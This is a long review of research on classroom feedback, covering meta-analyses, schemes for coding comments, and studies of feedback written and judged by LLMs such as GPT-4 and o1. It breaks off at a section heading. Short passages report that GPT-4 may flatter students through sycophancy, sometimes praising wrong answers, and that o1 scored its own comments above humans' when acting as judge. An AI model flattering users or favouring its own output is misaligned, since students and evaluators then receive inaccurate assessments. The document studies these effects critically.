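In 2020, Wisniewski and two colleagues, including Hattie, analyzed the individual studies from 32 meta-analyses used in Hattie's earlier syntheses, rather than averaging the meta-analyses' results. They found 732 studies and kept 435, with 994 effects and about 61,000 participants. The average effect size was 0.55, and 17% of the effects were negative.

Wisniewski and colleagues then removed 35 extreme values, which lowered the average effect to 0.48. The most extreme came from a meta-analysis by Standley on music as a reward. For one study of a maths test, with 20 students in each group, Standley had calculated four effects: 1.74, 3.88, 5.60 and 11.98. The last would put one group's average almost 12 standard deviations above the other's. The original study had published no standard deviations, so they couldn't tell how Standley had calculated the effects,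 and Standley did not answer their query. They also found that 82 of the 98 studies in that meta-analysis had nothing to do with schools.

An effect size of 0.48 means that the average student with feedback does better than about 68% of those without it. Wisniewski and colleagues say this is far below 0.79 because they counted each study only once, gave more precise studies more weight, and excluded studies that lacked data or had no educational setting. They think the exclusions mattered most. They don't mention that the 13 averages printed in 2007 have a mean of 0.53, so there is little difference from 0.48 to explain.

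The more useful part of their paper is about what the feedback contained. They sorted it into three types:

| Type | What it contains | Effects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement or punishment | A pleasant or unpleasant consequence, with almost no information about the task | 39 | 0.24 |
| Corrective | Whether the answer is right, and usually the correct answer | 238 | 0.46 |
| High-information | The same, plus information that helps students understand or manage their own work | 42 | 0.99 |

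"The Power of Feedback Revisited" concludes that feedback works better the more information it contains, and the order of the three averages supports this. The size of the average for high-information feedback is less certain. The coders assigned a type to only 319 of the 959 remaining effects, and the high-information group makes up about 4% of the 959. They relied on the studies' abstracts, which seldom describe feedback in enough detail to classify it.

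The paper also changes its definition of the top group, high-information feedback. In the methods section, this feedback has to include information on self-regulation, such as how students monitor their attention or motivation, but in the discussion it only sometimes does. Readers therefore can't tell which component of the feedback accounts for the 0.99.

The variation among results is a further reason for caution. Wisniewski and colleagues report I², an estimate of the share of variation between effects that isn't due to chance. It was 83% for all the effects together and still 74% within the high-information group. So even the best type of feedback worked much better in some studies than in others, for reasons the three categories don't capture.

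They also found that feedback had a smaller average effect on motivation (0.33) than on knowledge and thinking skills (0.51), and that 21% of the effects on motivation were negative. Rewards or punishments without information produced 86% of those negative effects. A friendly tone without information may therefore fail even to motivate students, although the studies examined rewards and punishments rather than cheerful comments.

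### Telling students why an answer is wrong

Computer-based exercises allow a cleaner comparison of kinds of feedback, because a program gives every student in a group the same kind. In *Effects of feedback in a computer-based learning environment on students' learning outcomes* (2015), Van der Kleij and colleagues pooled 70 effects from 40 studies of such exercises. They had started with more than 1,600, according to Washington Monthly.

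Telling students only whether they were right had almost no effect on learning (effect size 0.05). Giving the correct answer had a larger effect (0.32), and giving an explanation had the largest (0.49). The advantage of explanations was especially clear for higher-order learning, which goes beyond remembering facts. Effects were larger in mathematics than in science, social science or languages, and smaller in schools than in higher education. Individual effects ranged from −0.78 to 2.29, so giving an explanation does not guarantee that students will learn more.

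In an earlier experiment, *Effects of feedback in a computer-based assessment for learning* (Van der Kleij, Eggen and colleagues, 2012), some of the same researchers randomly assigned students at a Dutch higher education institution to one of three kinds of feedback. Two groups got the correct answers with explanations, either immediately or after a delay, and the third learned only which answers were right. The groups did not differ significantly on the final test. The explanations may still have helped, but the average of 0.49 includes courses where researchers detected no benefit.

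Explanations also differ. *Beyond right or wrong* (Ryan, Judd and colleagues, 2020) compared three kinds of feedback in an experiment with 64 second-year medical students in Melbourne and Toronto. The students first answered 17 multiple-choice questions about patients. For example, a question might describe the signs a doctor finds when examining someone with a faulty heart valve and ask for the diagnosis.

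Right/wrong feedback told students whether they had chosen correctly and which option was correct. Response-oriented feedback briefly explained why each option was right or wrong. Concept-focused feedback explained the principle behind the question, here how a faulty valve changes blood flow and why faults in different valves produce different signs. All three are task-level feedback in Hattie and Timperley's model, so the experiment compares kinds of information within one level.

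Each student received all three kinds of feedback, on different questions, and the researchers rotated which questions got which kind, so stronger students could not end up mostly in one condition. The students then answered 34 new questions straight away and another 34 a week later, with no further feedback. Half of the questions tested near transfer, such as a different patient with almost the same signs. The rest tested far transfer, such as a patient with a different faulty valve.

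| Feedback on the first question | Average score on the new questions | Typical reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Right/wrong | 51.3% | 3 seconds |
| Response-oriented | 56.3% | 25 seconds |
| Concept-focused | 59.4% | 52 seconds |

Both kinds of explanation led to higher scores than right/wrong feedback, with effect sizes of 0.2 and 0.4. The 3-point difference between the two kinds of explanation was not statistically significant. Ryan and colleagues had expected concept-focused feedback to help more on far transfer, where a principle should be most useful, but the pattern was much the same for both kinds of question. Scores did not drop significantly over the week.

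Explanations may have helped mainly the students who got the first question wrong, which the averages don't show. After a wrong answer, far-transfer scores were 46% with right/wrong feedback, 52% with response-oriented feedback and 59% with concept-focused feedback. After a correct answer, they were 53%, 50% and 54%. The statistical test for this pattern was not significant, and Ryan and colleagues present it as something for a larger study to check. If it is confirmed, it would make sense to save long explanations for students who made a mistake.

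Students spent about 17 times as long on concept-focused feedback as on right/wrong feedback, so part of the gain from concept-focused feedback may come from thinking about the topic for longer. This might not matter to a teacher, since students seldom spend an extra minute thinking about a topic unless they have something to read. It matters more when deciding what a comment should say, because another minute of practice might have helped as much. The experiment had no group without feedback, so it can't show whether right/wrong feedback helped at all.

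The results also conflict with the older multiple-choice experiment that Hattie and Timperley cite, in which students did best when they saw only the correct answer. Those students worked with a text in front of them, while the medical students had to apply principles to new patients. Explanations may be more useful for the second task, which could account for the conflict, but the two experiments differ in so many other ways that this is a guess.

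Practical guidance mostly agrees with this evidence. Valerie Shute's 2008 review *Focus on Formative Feedback* advises teachers and designers to comment on the task and not the learner, to explain the what, how and why of a problem, and to give feedback in manageable pieces so that students don't stop reading. It also recommends using praise sparingly and overall grades with care. The Education Endowment Foundation, a British charity that advises schools on research, favours feedback on the task, the subject and self-regulation strategies over general remarks or comments on personal characteristics. These recommendations rest on much of the same research, so their agreement adds little independent support.

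### Can anyone average such different studies?

The usual criticism of Hattie's method, a version of which Downes quotes, is that averaging very different results produces a meaningless number. This applies fairly well to the 2007 table, where a single number covers sweets for good behaviour, corrections on a science test, and the difference between immediate and delayed feedback.

Wisniewski and colleagues reply that researchers may combine unlike studies to make a general statement, as long as they treat it as a first step toward finding out why the results differ. This is a reasonable defence of their own paper, which did look for those reasons, but it works less well for a league table, where readers see only the rank. The average also doesn't help someone writing a comment, who has usually already decided to give feedback and needs to know which kind to give.

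A reader commenting on a post by the statistician Gelman (2018) raised another objection, that Hattie had averaged two different kinds of study. Some compare students who got feedback with students who didn't. Others test the same students before and after, and count the whole improvement as the effect of feedback, including whatever the students would have learned anyway. In the 2020 data, the before-and-after studies averaged an effect of 0.63 and the controlled ones 0.42, so a third of the apparent effect in the before-and-after studies may have nothing to do with feedback.

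Robert Slavin, an education researcher, criticized the quality of the studies more broadly in a letter to Education Week (2018). He had looked up the individual studies in every meta-analysis he could find behind Hattie's feedback figure with an average above 0.40. He found many tiny, brief laboratory studies, studies without control groups, and tests that the researchers had written themselves. A test written by the experimenter tends to cover exactly what the feedback covered, which makes the effect look larger. Slavin's description may not fit the meta-analyses with lower averages, which he didn't check, but the ones he did check are those that raise the overall figure.

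Journals may also favor positive results. Wisniewski and colleagues found an average effect size of 0.49 in journal articles and 0.36 in dissertations. Small studies with unusually large effects were also overrepresented among the journal articles, but not among the dissertations. This would be expected if researchers struggle to publish small studies that find no effect.

A cautious estimate of the average effect of feedback is around 0.4, close to the 0.42 from controlled studies and to Kluger and DeNisi's 0.38. Even that estimate relies heavily on old research, since half of the effects in the 2020 meta-analysis come from 1985 or earlier. Weak designs are still a problem in more recent collections. Evidence for Learning's *Feedback*, an Australian summary last updated in 2021, draws on 155 studies and rates the evidence as high, but takes a point off because so many of them are not randomised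 trials.

These objections weaken comparisons between kinds of feedback less. If researcher-made tests inflate every effect by a similar amount, they don't change the difference between 0.05 for telling students only whether an answer is right and 0.49 for an explanation. But that difference would not hold if the studies of explanations were also the weaker ones. Wisniewski and colleagues report each study characteristic separately, so their results can't rule out that high-information feedback had an effect of 0.99 partly because more of those studies lacked a control group. Ryan and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the same students all three kinds of feedback, which makes their study of 64 people more informative than its size suggests.

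### What researchers have tested about the levels

Much of this evidence is about how informative the feedback is. Hattie and Timperley claim more specifically that feedback on the process and on self-regulation is powerful for deep learning, that task feedback is powerful when students can use it to improve their strategies, and that feedback about the person is the least effective. None of the meta-analyses compares these four levels with one another, so support for the different parts of this claim comes from separate evidence.

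For task-level feedback, Hattie and Timperley cite three meta-analyses with average effect sizes of 1.13, 0.82 and 0.74. These pooled whole packages of teaching methods. One combined cues, participation, reinforcement, feedback and corrections, any of which could have produced the gain. Corrective feedback on its own averages only 0.37 in the second table of their 2007 paper. There is still good evidence that task-level feedback can improve learning, because both Ryan and colleagues and the 2015 meta-analysis found that better task information led to better results.

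The case that process feedback is more effective than task feedback relies mainly on a 1989 review and on a 1990 study by Christopher Earley and colleagues. In the 1990 study, which comes closest to a direct test, Earley and colleagues concluded that process feedback, combined with goals, shaped people's strategies much more efficiently than outcome feedback. Better strategies should lead to more learning, but this conclusion is about strategies rather than learning. The high average effect of high-information feedback also supports the case, but it isn't decisive because that category always includes task information too.

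Evidence on self-regulation is the most indirect. Hattie and Timperley draw on research about how students judge their own work, ask for help and explain their failures, but they give no average effect for comments at this level. The only large figure they give is a prediction, quoted from Kluger and DeNisi, that feedback could produce gains of more than one standard deviation if it strengthens people's confidence and self-regulation and directs their attention back to the task.

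Research supports the claim that praise adds little to learning, but it provides much weaker evidence that praising the person is worse than praising the work. The average effect of praise was 0.12 in a 1981 meta-analysis of teachers' praise and 0.09 in Kluger and DeNisi's meta-analysis. The second figure is for praise about the task, so it doesn't measure the effect of praising the person. Hattie and Timperley's model treats "your graph is excellent" and "you are excellent" as different kinds of comment. They also admit that reviewers don't always separate empty praise from praise that contains information.

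A direct test would give students comments of the same length and accuracy on the same piece of work, with only the level changed, and then set them a new task. Until then, a scoring scheme based on the levels measures whether a comment has features that a respected theory recommends, and some of those features have far better support than others:

| Feature of a comment | Support | Main evidence |
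|---|---|---|
| Explains the answer instead of only marking it right or wrong | Fairly strong | 0.49 against 0.05 in the 2015 meta-analysis; Ryan and colleagues agree, though the 2012 experiment found no significant difference |
| Gives the correct answer | Moderate | 0.32 against 0.05 in the 2015 meta-analysis |
| Doesn't rely on praise | Moderate | Low averages in several meta-analyses, mostly for praise in general |
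| Avoids threatening the student's self-esteem | Moderate | 0.47 against 0.08, but from comparing different studies |
| Points out what has changed since earlier attempts | Limited | 0.55 against 0.28, from only 50 effects with this feature |
| Comes without a mark | Limited | Butler's experiment |
| Explains the underlying concept and not just the options | Limited | A 3-point advantage that was not significant |
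| Addresses the process or self-regulation as well as the task | Limited | Mostly inferred; the 0.99 for high-information feedback mixes the levels |

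## How comments are scored against the model

At the end of the semester, Herklotz and colleagues asked the Munich statistics students about the comments GPT-4 had written on their practice exam in January 2024. Of those who answered, 93% found the comments rather useful or very useful. This rating is a good reason to keep offering the comments, but it doesn't show which levels of feedback they contained.

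Each student gave one rating for up to 38 comments. A student who learned a lot from three explanations and skipped the rest could give the same rating as one who enjoyed reading "Well done!" Students also can't lower their rating for a mistake they haven't noticed, and about 7% of the comments contained an error.

Ratings also depend on what students compare the comments with. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Meyer and others in which students found GPT-3.5's comments far more useful than a general instruction to revise (effect size 1.19), although their revisions were only slightly better (0.19).

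Researchers' descriptions can be just as vague. The Center for Assessment's *Evaluating Generative AI Feedback in Classroom Assessment* found that reviews of research on AI feedback called comments "personalized" without explaining what the AI had tailored to the student. Often the word meant only that the reply came in real time.

### From a comment to data

Coders answer several narrow questions about a comment instead of judging whether it was helpful. Herklotz and colleagues use the same six categories as Ippisch and colleagues. Three are Hattie and Timperley's process, self-regulation and self levels. The other three divide the task level into the kinds of information that Ryan and colleagues compared in their experiment with medical students.

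The Munich coders divided each comment into passages and gave each passage the category whose question it answered. For example, suppose an LLM sends an 80-word comment to the bus-stop student, who chose the mean of 6 minutes to describe waits of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 18 minutes:

| Category | Question the passage answers | Passage | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right/wrong | Is the answer correct? | "Your answer is not correct." | 5 (6%) |
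| Response-oriented | Why is it correct or incorrect? | "The mean is 6 minutes, but four of the five people waited 4 minutes or less, so 6 is too high for a typical wait." | 25 (31%) |
| Concept-focused | What is the idea behind the task? | "The mean adds up every value, so one extreme value can pull it away from the others, whereas the median is only the middle one." | 25 (31%) |
| Process | Which strategies would help the student learn? | "Leave out the 18 and work out the mean and the median again." | 13 (16%) |
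| Self-regulation | How can students check and manage their own learning? | "Before your next answer, compare your value with the data." | 10 (13%) |
| Self | How good is the student? | "Great job!" | 2 (3%) |

The Munich coders treated short, general praise such as "Great job!" as a remark about the student, though it might refer to the answer. LLMs sometimes give this kind of praise for a wrong answer.

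Real comments are harder to sort. One Munich comment ended with a request to include the mode in future answers. Herklotz and colleagues admit that this could count as self-regulation, because it concerns how the student handles later tasks. They coded it as process because it directs the student back to the mode as a measure. In another comment, they coded an instruction to check every option carefully as self-regulation.

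They also gave every passage exactly one category, so the shares add up to 100%. But a sentence can serve two functions. For example, "6 is too high because the mean adds up every value, even an extreme one" explains both the answer and the concept, so a coder has to split the sentence or ignore one of its functions.

Normally two people then code the same comments separately, so that researchers can calculate kappa. The Munich check was weaker, and the researchers report no kappa. Two of them tried the scheme on part of one task and discussed the results, then split the 276 comments on four tasks between them and reviewed each other's decisions. They found no disagreements, but it is easier to accept a colleague's decision than to reach the same one independently.

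Getting people to agree when they code comments separately can take a lot of work. Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing*, sorted comments on university essays into seven types. Two of them separately coded 50 teachers' comments, compared their answers, rewrote the rules, and repeated the process with new comments. They reached a kappa of 0.77 in the fourth round.

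### Presence and coverage

After categorizing the passages, researchers can count how many comments contain a category (presence) or measure how much of the text belongs to it (coverage). The comment above contains all six categories, so each has a presence of 100%, but 69% of its words are about the task and only 13% are about self-regulation.

Suppose a second student chooses the median and receives the comment "Correct. Well done!" Across the two comments, praise has a presence of 100% and process feedback 50%. But praise makes up only 4 of the 83 words (5%), while process feedback makes up 13 (16%). In Munich, Herklotz and colleagues also found that praise appeared in 68% of the comments but took up 3% of the text, measured in characters.

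Coverage also depends on how researchers average it. Pooling the text gives long comments more influence and puts praise at 5% in this example. If researchers instead averaged the share of praise in each comment (2.5% and 67%), every student's comment would count equally and the result would be 35%.

Both measures can mislead. Presence counts two words of praise the same as a 25-word explanation. Coverage favors wordy feedback, because if an LLM uses 50 words for an explanation that could take 25, that category's share grows and all the others shrink. A short question such as "Which measure changes?" may help the student more than either explanation, but it will never cover much text.

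### What other schemes add

The Munich scheme leaves out Hattie and Timperley's three questions. Dai and colleagues (2024), whose study Chen and colleagues summarise, coded the three questions as well as the four levels, which gives seven yes-or-no labels. Two experts applied these labels to comments by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the instructors on 103 project proposals from a postgraduate data science course. The experts' agreement (kappa) was above 0.7 for every label.

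The bus-stop comment contains feed back and feed forward, but it would probably not be labelled feed up, because it doesn't explain what a "typical" value should do. Under these seven labels, its verdict and both its explanations would all count as "task". The labels would therefore not distinguish marking an answer from explaining it, although that difference has the best evidence behind it.

Labelling questions and levels separately also fails to show which level goes with which question. A comment that criticises the student's method and ends with "Now do exercise 5" contains both process feedback and feed forward. But the next step is another task, so the student still has no better method to try.

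Steiss, Tate and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the Quality of Human and ChatGPT Feedback on Students' Writing*, scored comments instead of labelling them. They rated each comment from 1 to 5 on five dimensions: whether it referred to the criteria for the essay, gave clear directions for improvement, was accurate, focused on the most important features, and had a supportive tone. "Where is the evidence?" was an example of a vague direction. A clear one would mark where evidence was needed and suggest some from a particular source.

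The levels leave out two of these dimensions, accuracy and whether the advice is a sensible priority for the student. A confident explanation of the wrong concept is still concept-focused. As an example of poor prioritizing, Steiss and colleagues describe telling a student to address a counterargument when the essay has no clear main claim yet. Such advice could still count as process feedback in the Munich scheme.

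Grading a comment takes more judgment than labeling it, and knowing who wrote it may influence the rater. Steiss and colleagues didn't tell their raters which comments came from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), but the raters could often recognize them by their style. ChatGPT's comments averaged 3.6 points, compared with 4.0 for those of 16 trained educators, according to FutureEd's *From the Field*.

Like Panadero and Lipnevich, Almousa and colleagues object that Hattie and Timperley's model mixes content with purpose. So they adapted a scheme by the psychologist Susanne Narciss, whose feedback types include mistakes, concepts, task requirements and requests for more detail, and compared how often LLMs and expert teachers used each type. This method doesn't require deciding in advance which type is best, but it assumes that the teachers' balance of types is worth copying, and a teacher with forty essays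 to mark may comment on whatever is quickest to explain.

### o1 against nine teaching assistants

Chen and colleagues combined several of these ideas in a direct comparison of human and LLM comments. They used an introductory Python course at the University of Illinois, where about 300 students read short pieces of code and describe their purpose in plain English. The course normally tells students only whether they are right and shows them sample answers. The researchers wanted comments that would help a student make a second attempt, so they also judged whether each comment avoided giving away the answer, a criterion the Munich scheme lacks.

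Their rubric has five criteria, each worth 0 to 2 points:

| Criterion | What earns 2 points | Kappa between human raters | Kappa between humans and o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment | Names something important that the student got right | 0.52–0.61 | 0.29–0.40 |
| Identification | States a key error or omission clearly | 0.44–0.46 | 0.14–0.28 |
| Guidance | Gives specific advice that is likely to improve the answer or the student's understanding | 0.52–0.60 | 0.26–0.42 |
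| Concealment | Reveals nothing beyond what the student already understands | 0.67–0.75 | 0.53–0.63 |
| Conversational language | Speaks to the student clearly, naturally and briefly | 0.24–0.46 | 0.26–0.29 |
| Total (0–10) | | 0.55–0.58 | 0.31–0.41 |

The first two criteria correspond to "How am I going?" and guidance corresponds to "Where to next?" Chen and colleagues left out "Where am I going?" because the goal was the same in every task. They used weighted kappa, in which a two-point disagreement counts more than a one-point disagreement.

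One example is a function that calculates the mean of a list of numbers. A student wrote that it computes "the average of the function". The comment replied that the student was right about the average, but that the code averages the function's parameter, not the function itself. The comment got full marks for acknowledgment, identification and guidance, 0 for concealment because it supplied the missing part of the answer, and 1 for language, for a total of 7.

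The researchers selected 90 student answers to 15 questions. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from late 2024, wrote a comment on each. Nine teaching assistants each commented on 30 answers, which gave 270 human comments, three per answer. The assistants had no time limit. They and o1 received guidelines that matched the five criteria, but the researchers slightly refined the wording for o1.

Three of the researchers then scored all 360 comments without knowing who had written them. They practised on three sets of 20 and discussed their disagreements before scoring the rest separately. The final score for each criterion was the median of their three scores.

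On average, o1 scored 8.50 out of 10. The nine assistants' averages ranged from 5.97 to 9.63, with a mean of 7.91, and two of them averaged higher than o1. The main advantage of o1 was consistency, since 79% of its comments scored at least 8, compared with 62% of the assistants'. But every assistant wrote a better comment than o1 on some answers.

The best assistant was also a co-instructor of the course and addressed all the criteria in a consistent format. The weakest typically wrote "Incorrect answer" and then gave the solution. Chen and colleagues think much of the variation came from how able or willing assistants were to follow the instructions. If so, the rubric scores partly measure how well someone follows instructions, which LLMs do well. An afternoon of training might have removed much of the difference.

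Length may also have affected the scores. o1 wrote about 61 words per comment, while the assistants averaged about 35. Longer comments tended to score higher, but with only ten writers the correlation (0.50) could easily be due to chance. The assistant with the longest comments, averaging 83 words, scored 7.80, mainly because the comments gave away too much.

The study shows that o1 could write better comments than a typical teaching assistant in this course, by the rubric designers' standards. No student revised an answer in response to any of the comments.

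### Letting an LLM do the scoring

Human scoring is slow, so many researchers use an LLM judge. Chen and colleagues tested o1 as a judge by giving it the same rubric and all 360 comments. It scored its own comments higher than the human raters did, and the assistants' comments lower. The increase for its own comments was especially large on acknowledgment, identification and concealment.

Using another company's model may not solve this problem. Chen and colleagues cite research suggesting that LLM judges prefer text that is more predictable to them, whoever wrote it, and *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes the same finding. A model's writing tends to be predictable to other models trained on similar text. *MAGIC* (2025) compared o4-mini's preferences with human ones on only 12 pairs of essay comments, each with one human and one LLM comment. Two human annotators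 agreed with each other moderately (kappa 0.58), but o4-mini hardly agreed with the final human verdicts (0.14) and tended to prefer the LLM comments.

o1 also misjudged comments when its own weren't involved. The human raters scored the best assistant far above another one (9.63 against 7.03), but o1 rated the two about equally.

Judges can also accept too many invalid comments. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 LLMs whether comments on school students' faulty Python programs were valid. The models typically accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. These errors barely affected overall accuracy because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. For example, given 1,000 comments, a judge with exactly those rates would accept 888 of the 925 valid ones and reject 19 of the 75 invalid ones, so it would be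 right 91% of the time while accepting 56 invalid comments.

A majority vote among the 14 judges caught only 19% of the invalid comments. Jain and colleagues caught 31% by rejecting a comment whenever at least four judges objected. They also used human labels to estimate how often each judge was wrong. Correcting for those errors let them estimate the share of valid comments to within 1.2 percentage points, but a teacher can't use that share to identify which comments to remove.

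Qian, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DeanLLM*, tested judges on Hattie and Timperley's categories themselves. Their rubric has 16 parts: the three questions and four levels, six criteria for the quality of the content, such as specificity and clarity, and three kinds of false or contradictory statement. Human coders labelled 200 LLM comments on artificial computer science assignments modelled on real ones. The researchers then compared some of these labels with the verdicts of four OpenAI models and of a version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained on 100 of the labelled comments:

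| Part of the rubric | Kappa, judges given only a prompt | Kappa, trained GPT-4.1 | Kappa, average human coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and levels | 0.46–0.52 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Quality of the content | −0.02–0.08 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| False statements | 0.12–0.43 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| Everything together | 0.59–0.62 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

The judges recognised questions and levels about as well as the humans did, though the human figures come from only 16 comments. Almousa and colleagues had similar success with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which agreed with human coders at a kappa of 0.78 when sorting comments into their seven types.

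The judges that had only a prompt were almost useless for assessing quality, matching the human scores 59% to 66% of the time. Two other trained versions of GPT-4.1 matched them 67.5% of the time with a kappa of exactly zero, which is the result a judge would get by giving every comment the same score.

The judges' kappa for the whole rubric, in the bottom row, is misleading. It is higher than the kappa for any of the rubric's parts, probably because some features are common and others are rare. If a rubric had two features, one present in every comment and one in none, a judge that always answered "yes" to the first and "no" to the second would get a perfect kappa on the pooled answers without reading any comments. A high overall kappa can therefore hide a judge's failure on the parts that matter most.

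These results suggest using LLMs to sort passages into categories and leaving judgments of quality to people, or at least having people check a sample of the LLM's judgments. Running the LLM again does not replace that check, because its scores can be consistent without matching people's. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study of two small models whose scores were highly repeatable but only weakly related to those of a human panel. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites research in which yes-or-no checklists improved agreement and panels of models from different companies reduced bias. It also cites evidence that models' mistakes become more alike as they become more capable, so combining newer judges may not cancel out their errors.

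### What a high score can hide

A comment can contain a type of feedback without that feedback being useful. Herklotz and colleagues found process feedback in more than half of the comments, but it was often a short remark about what the student seemed to understand rather than a strategy. Their guiding question also makes the category broader than Hattie and Timperley's. "Please review these concepts" counts as process feedback because it could help the student learn, although it doesn't describe a way of working on the task. Ippisch and colleagues acknowledge that their yes-or-no codes don't measure how useful a suggestion is.

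They still treat a comment as more effective the more levels it contains, because Hattie and Timperley want feedback to progress from one level to the next. But counting levels doesn't test for that progression, since a comment can get full marks with the levels in any order.

The choice of categories to average can also change which prompt scores higher. Ippisch and colleagues regard praise as the least effective level, but they include it when they average the six categories. One of their prompts for GPT-4o asked for the desired kinds of feedback, and another also contained an example comment. The prompt with the example averages 71% whether or not praise is counted, while the other averages 67% with praise and 78% without it. Ippisch and colleagues recommend the prompt without the example, but someone who looked only at their overall average would choose the wrong one.

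Qian and colleagues avoid this problem by giving praise no weight. Their "educational effectiveness" score gives 0.4 points each for feed forward, process and self-regulation, and 0.2 for the task level, then converts the total to a scale of 0 to 100. "Plan your revision and check your work next time" would probably count as feed forward and self-regulation, which earns 0.8 of 1.4 points, or 57 out of 100. A comment that only explained precisely why 6 is too high would earn 14, even though explaining an answer has much better experimental support than advising students to check their work.

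The researchers call these weights heuristic and cite Hattie and Timperley, as well as Shute, for them, but neither source contains such numbers. They also point out that process and self-regulation correlate strongly with the rest of the scale. This correlation shows that these features tend to occur in the same comments, but not that students learn more from them.

A total score can also hide a serious fault. Chen and colleagues say that comments with 8 points or more were generally acceptable, but that a 0 on any criterion made a comment unacceptable. A comment that gives away the answer but is otherwise perfect would still score 8. Requiring a minimum score on each criterion would exclude such a comment.

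Some criteria are easy for LLMs to meet. Nearly every comment in Chen and colleagues' study got full marks for conversational language. They had added this criterion because smaller models sometimes wrote incoherent replies, and they suggest dropping it. Qian and colleagues found that clarity scores varied just as little. Such criteria raise every LLM's score without separating good comments from bad ones, and they can favour the LLM in a comparison with a teacher who writes in a hurry. Steiss and colleagues gave points for a supportive tone after telling ChatGPT to be friendly and encouraging, although their educators still scored slightly higher on tone.

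### Why students' ratings are still useful

Coders can't tell whether a first-year student understands a comment, finds it condescending or stops reading halfway through. These reactions matter because, as Hattie and Mandouit argued in 2023, students use feedback only if they understand it and think it is worth the effort. Students might therefore not use a comment even if it has all the right levels.

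Politeness probably doesn't fully explain the Munich ratings either, since 37% of the students in the same survey were willing to say that the platform's interface for entering solutions was not user-friendly.

Weidlich et al. (2025), in *Teacher peer or AI*, treat students' perceptions of feedback and their learning gains as separate outcomes, both worth studying. This makes more sense than using one as a stand-in for the other. Ratings would be more informative if students rated each comment, as Herklotz and colleagues suggest, and could flag possible errors at the same time. Researchers could then compare the ratings with the codes to find out, for example, whether students prefer comments that explain their mistakes or comments that offer praise. Answers to a question such as "Do you know what to do next?" would also be easier to act on than answers to "Was this useful?"

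## What language models' comments contain at each level

Nearly all the comments that GPT-4 wrote on the Munich practice exam explained why the answer was right or wrong, but only about one in five contained anything on how students could check or manage their own work. Herklotz and colleagues coded 276 comments on four tasks, all written by GPT-4-0613, a version from June 2023.

### Mostly about the answer

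| Category | Presence (share of comments) | Coverage (share of text) | Rough share of the text where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response-oriented | 97% | 43% | 44% |
| Right/wrong | 90% | 13% | 14% |
| Self | 68% | 3% | 4% |
| Process | 60% | 16% | 27% |
| Concept-focused | 44% | 21% | 48% |
| Self-regulation | 21% | 4% | 19% |

The last column is coverage divided by presence, which would be exact if all the comments were equally long. Comments that explain a concept are probably longer than average, so the 48% is likely too high.

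GPT-4's praise was frequent but brief. More than half of its comments didn't explain any concepts, but explanations filled a large part of the rest. Feedback about self-regulation was rare and took up little space when it did occur.

The 97% is encouraging, given the evidence in favour of explaining answers. But 77% of the text overall was at the task level, and only about 4% of the words were about self-regulation. If the four tasks were typical, a student who answered all 38 in the exam would have found a self-regulation remark in about eight comments. One such remark, the advice to check every option, may help in the next multiple-choice test but wouldn't help a student judge whether the median suits a new set of data.

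The mix of feedback also varied by task. Like the bus-stop question, one task required students to choose between the mean and the median for data with outliers. Of the comments on that task, 36% contained self-regulation feedback, compared with 15–17% for the other three tasks, but only 25% explained a concept, compared with 46–58% for the others. Process feedback was most common (78%) in a task on calculating variances, perhaps because a calculation has steps to comment on. Praise was most common (87%) in the multiple-choice question about measures of central tendency.

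Herklotz and colleagues had thought that interpretation tasks might lead to more explanations of concepts, but they found little such pattern. Four tasks are too few to reveal one. Only one task was a calculation, for example, so the 78% could be typical of calculations or specific to that exercise.

GPT-4 gave different kinds of feedback even to students who gave the same answer to the same task. Among the students who forgot the mode, one was told that it was missing and that the standard deviation measures spread, but not what a measure of central tendency is. Another got a definition of both central tendency and spread. A third got separate definitions of the mean, the median and the mode, which make it easier to see why the three belong together. Scores had some effect on what GPT-4 wrote, but these three students had the same score, so whether their comments explained the concept seems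 to have been largely a matter of chance.

### Where the praise comes from

StudyLabs' system prompt asked for motivating language, which may help explain why two thirds of the comments contained praise. The prompt's instruction to stay strictly within the material provided may also have discouraged advice about how to study. The Munich percentages therefore describe GPT-4 with this prompt, and a different prompt might have produced quite different percentages.

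Herklotz and colleagues mention sycophancy as a second possible cause of the praise. Developers train LLMs partly on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer answers that approve of what they did, so the model may flatter users without being told to. The Munich data can't separate the two causes because every comment came from the same prompt.

A study at the University of Trento makes it less likely that the prompt was the only cause of the praise. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models' Educational Feedback in Higher Education*, Agostini and Picasso (2026) examined comments on the work of 142 trainee teachers, who had worked in 35 groups to redesign a failed lesson. Seven LLMs, in the versions available in Italy in September 2024, each commented on all 35 designs. They were told to act as an impartial university lecturer, avoid personal opinions, apply the marking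 criteria and offer constructive suggestions. They were not told to be encouraging, but all 245 comments contained praise.

The 100% isn't directly comparable with Munich's 68%, because Agostini and Picasso used a scheme by Hughes, Smith and Creese that sorts feedback into praise, critique, advice and questions rather than Hattie and Timperley's levels. One of their examples of praise is "Excellent work on structuring your intervention clearly and logically", which specifies what was excellent. The Munich coders counted only praise like "Good job!" as self-level feedback. A project design also has more to praise than a couple of ticked boxes, and a human lecturer might well have found something good in all 35.

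GPT-4o coded the comments, including its own, and some of the results look unreliable. The paper's example of Mixtral's advice for future learning is a sentence recommending that "evaluators" give more guidance. That would be an odd thing to write to students, and it sounds more like GPT-4o's opinion of the comments it was coding. The same criticism of a plan for a classroom debate appears as an example of both criticism of content and criticism of approach. In the discussion, 18% of Llama's comments contain advice for future learning, but in the table of results the figure is 18 out of 35, or 51%.

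The finding about praise probably holds despite these problems, because praise is easy to recognise and all seven models had the same result. Smaller differences between the models may not be reliable. Agostini and Picasso judge Mistral Large the best and most balanced of the seven, but a single miscoded comment could change the ranking. Out of a possible 315 points, Mistral Large scored 218, Gemini 1.5 Pro 217 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 215.

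### Why process feedback was more common on project proposals

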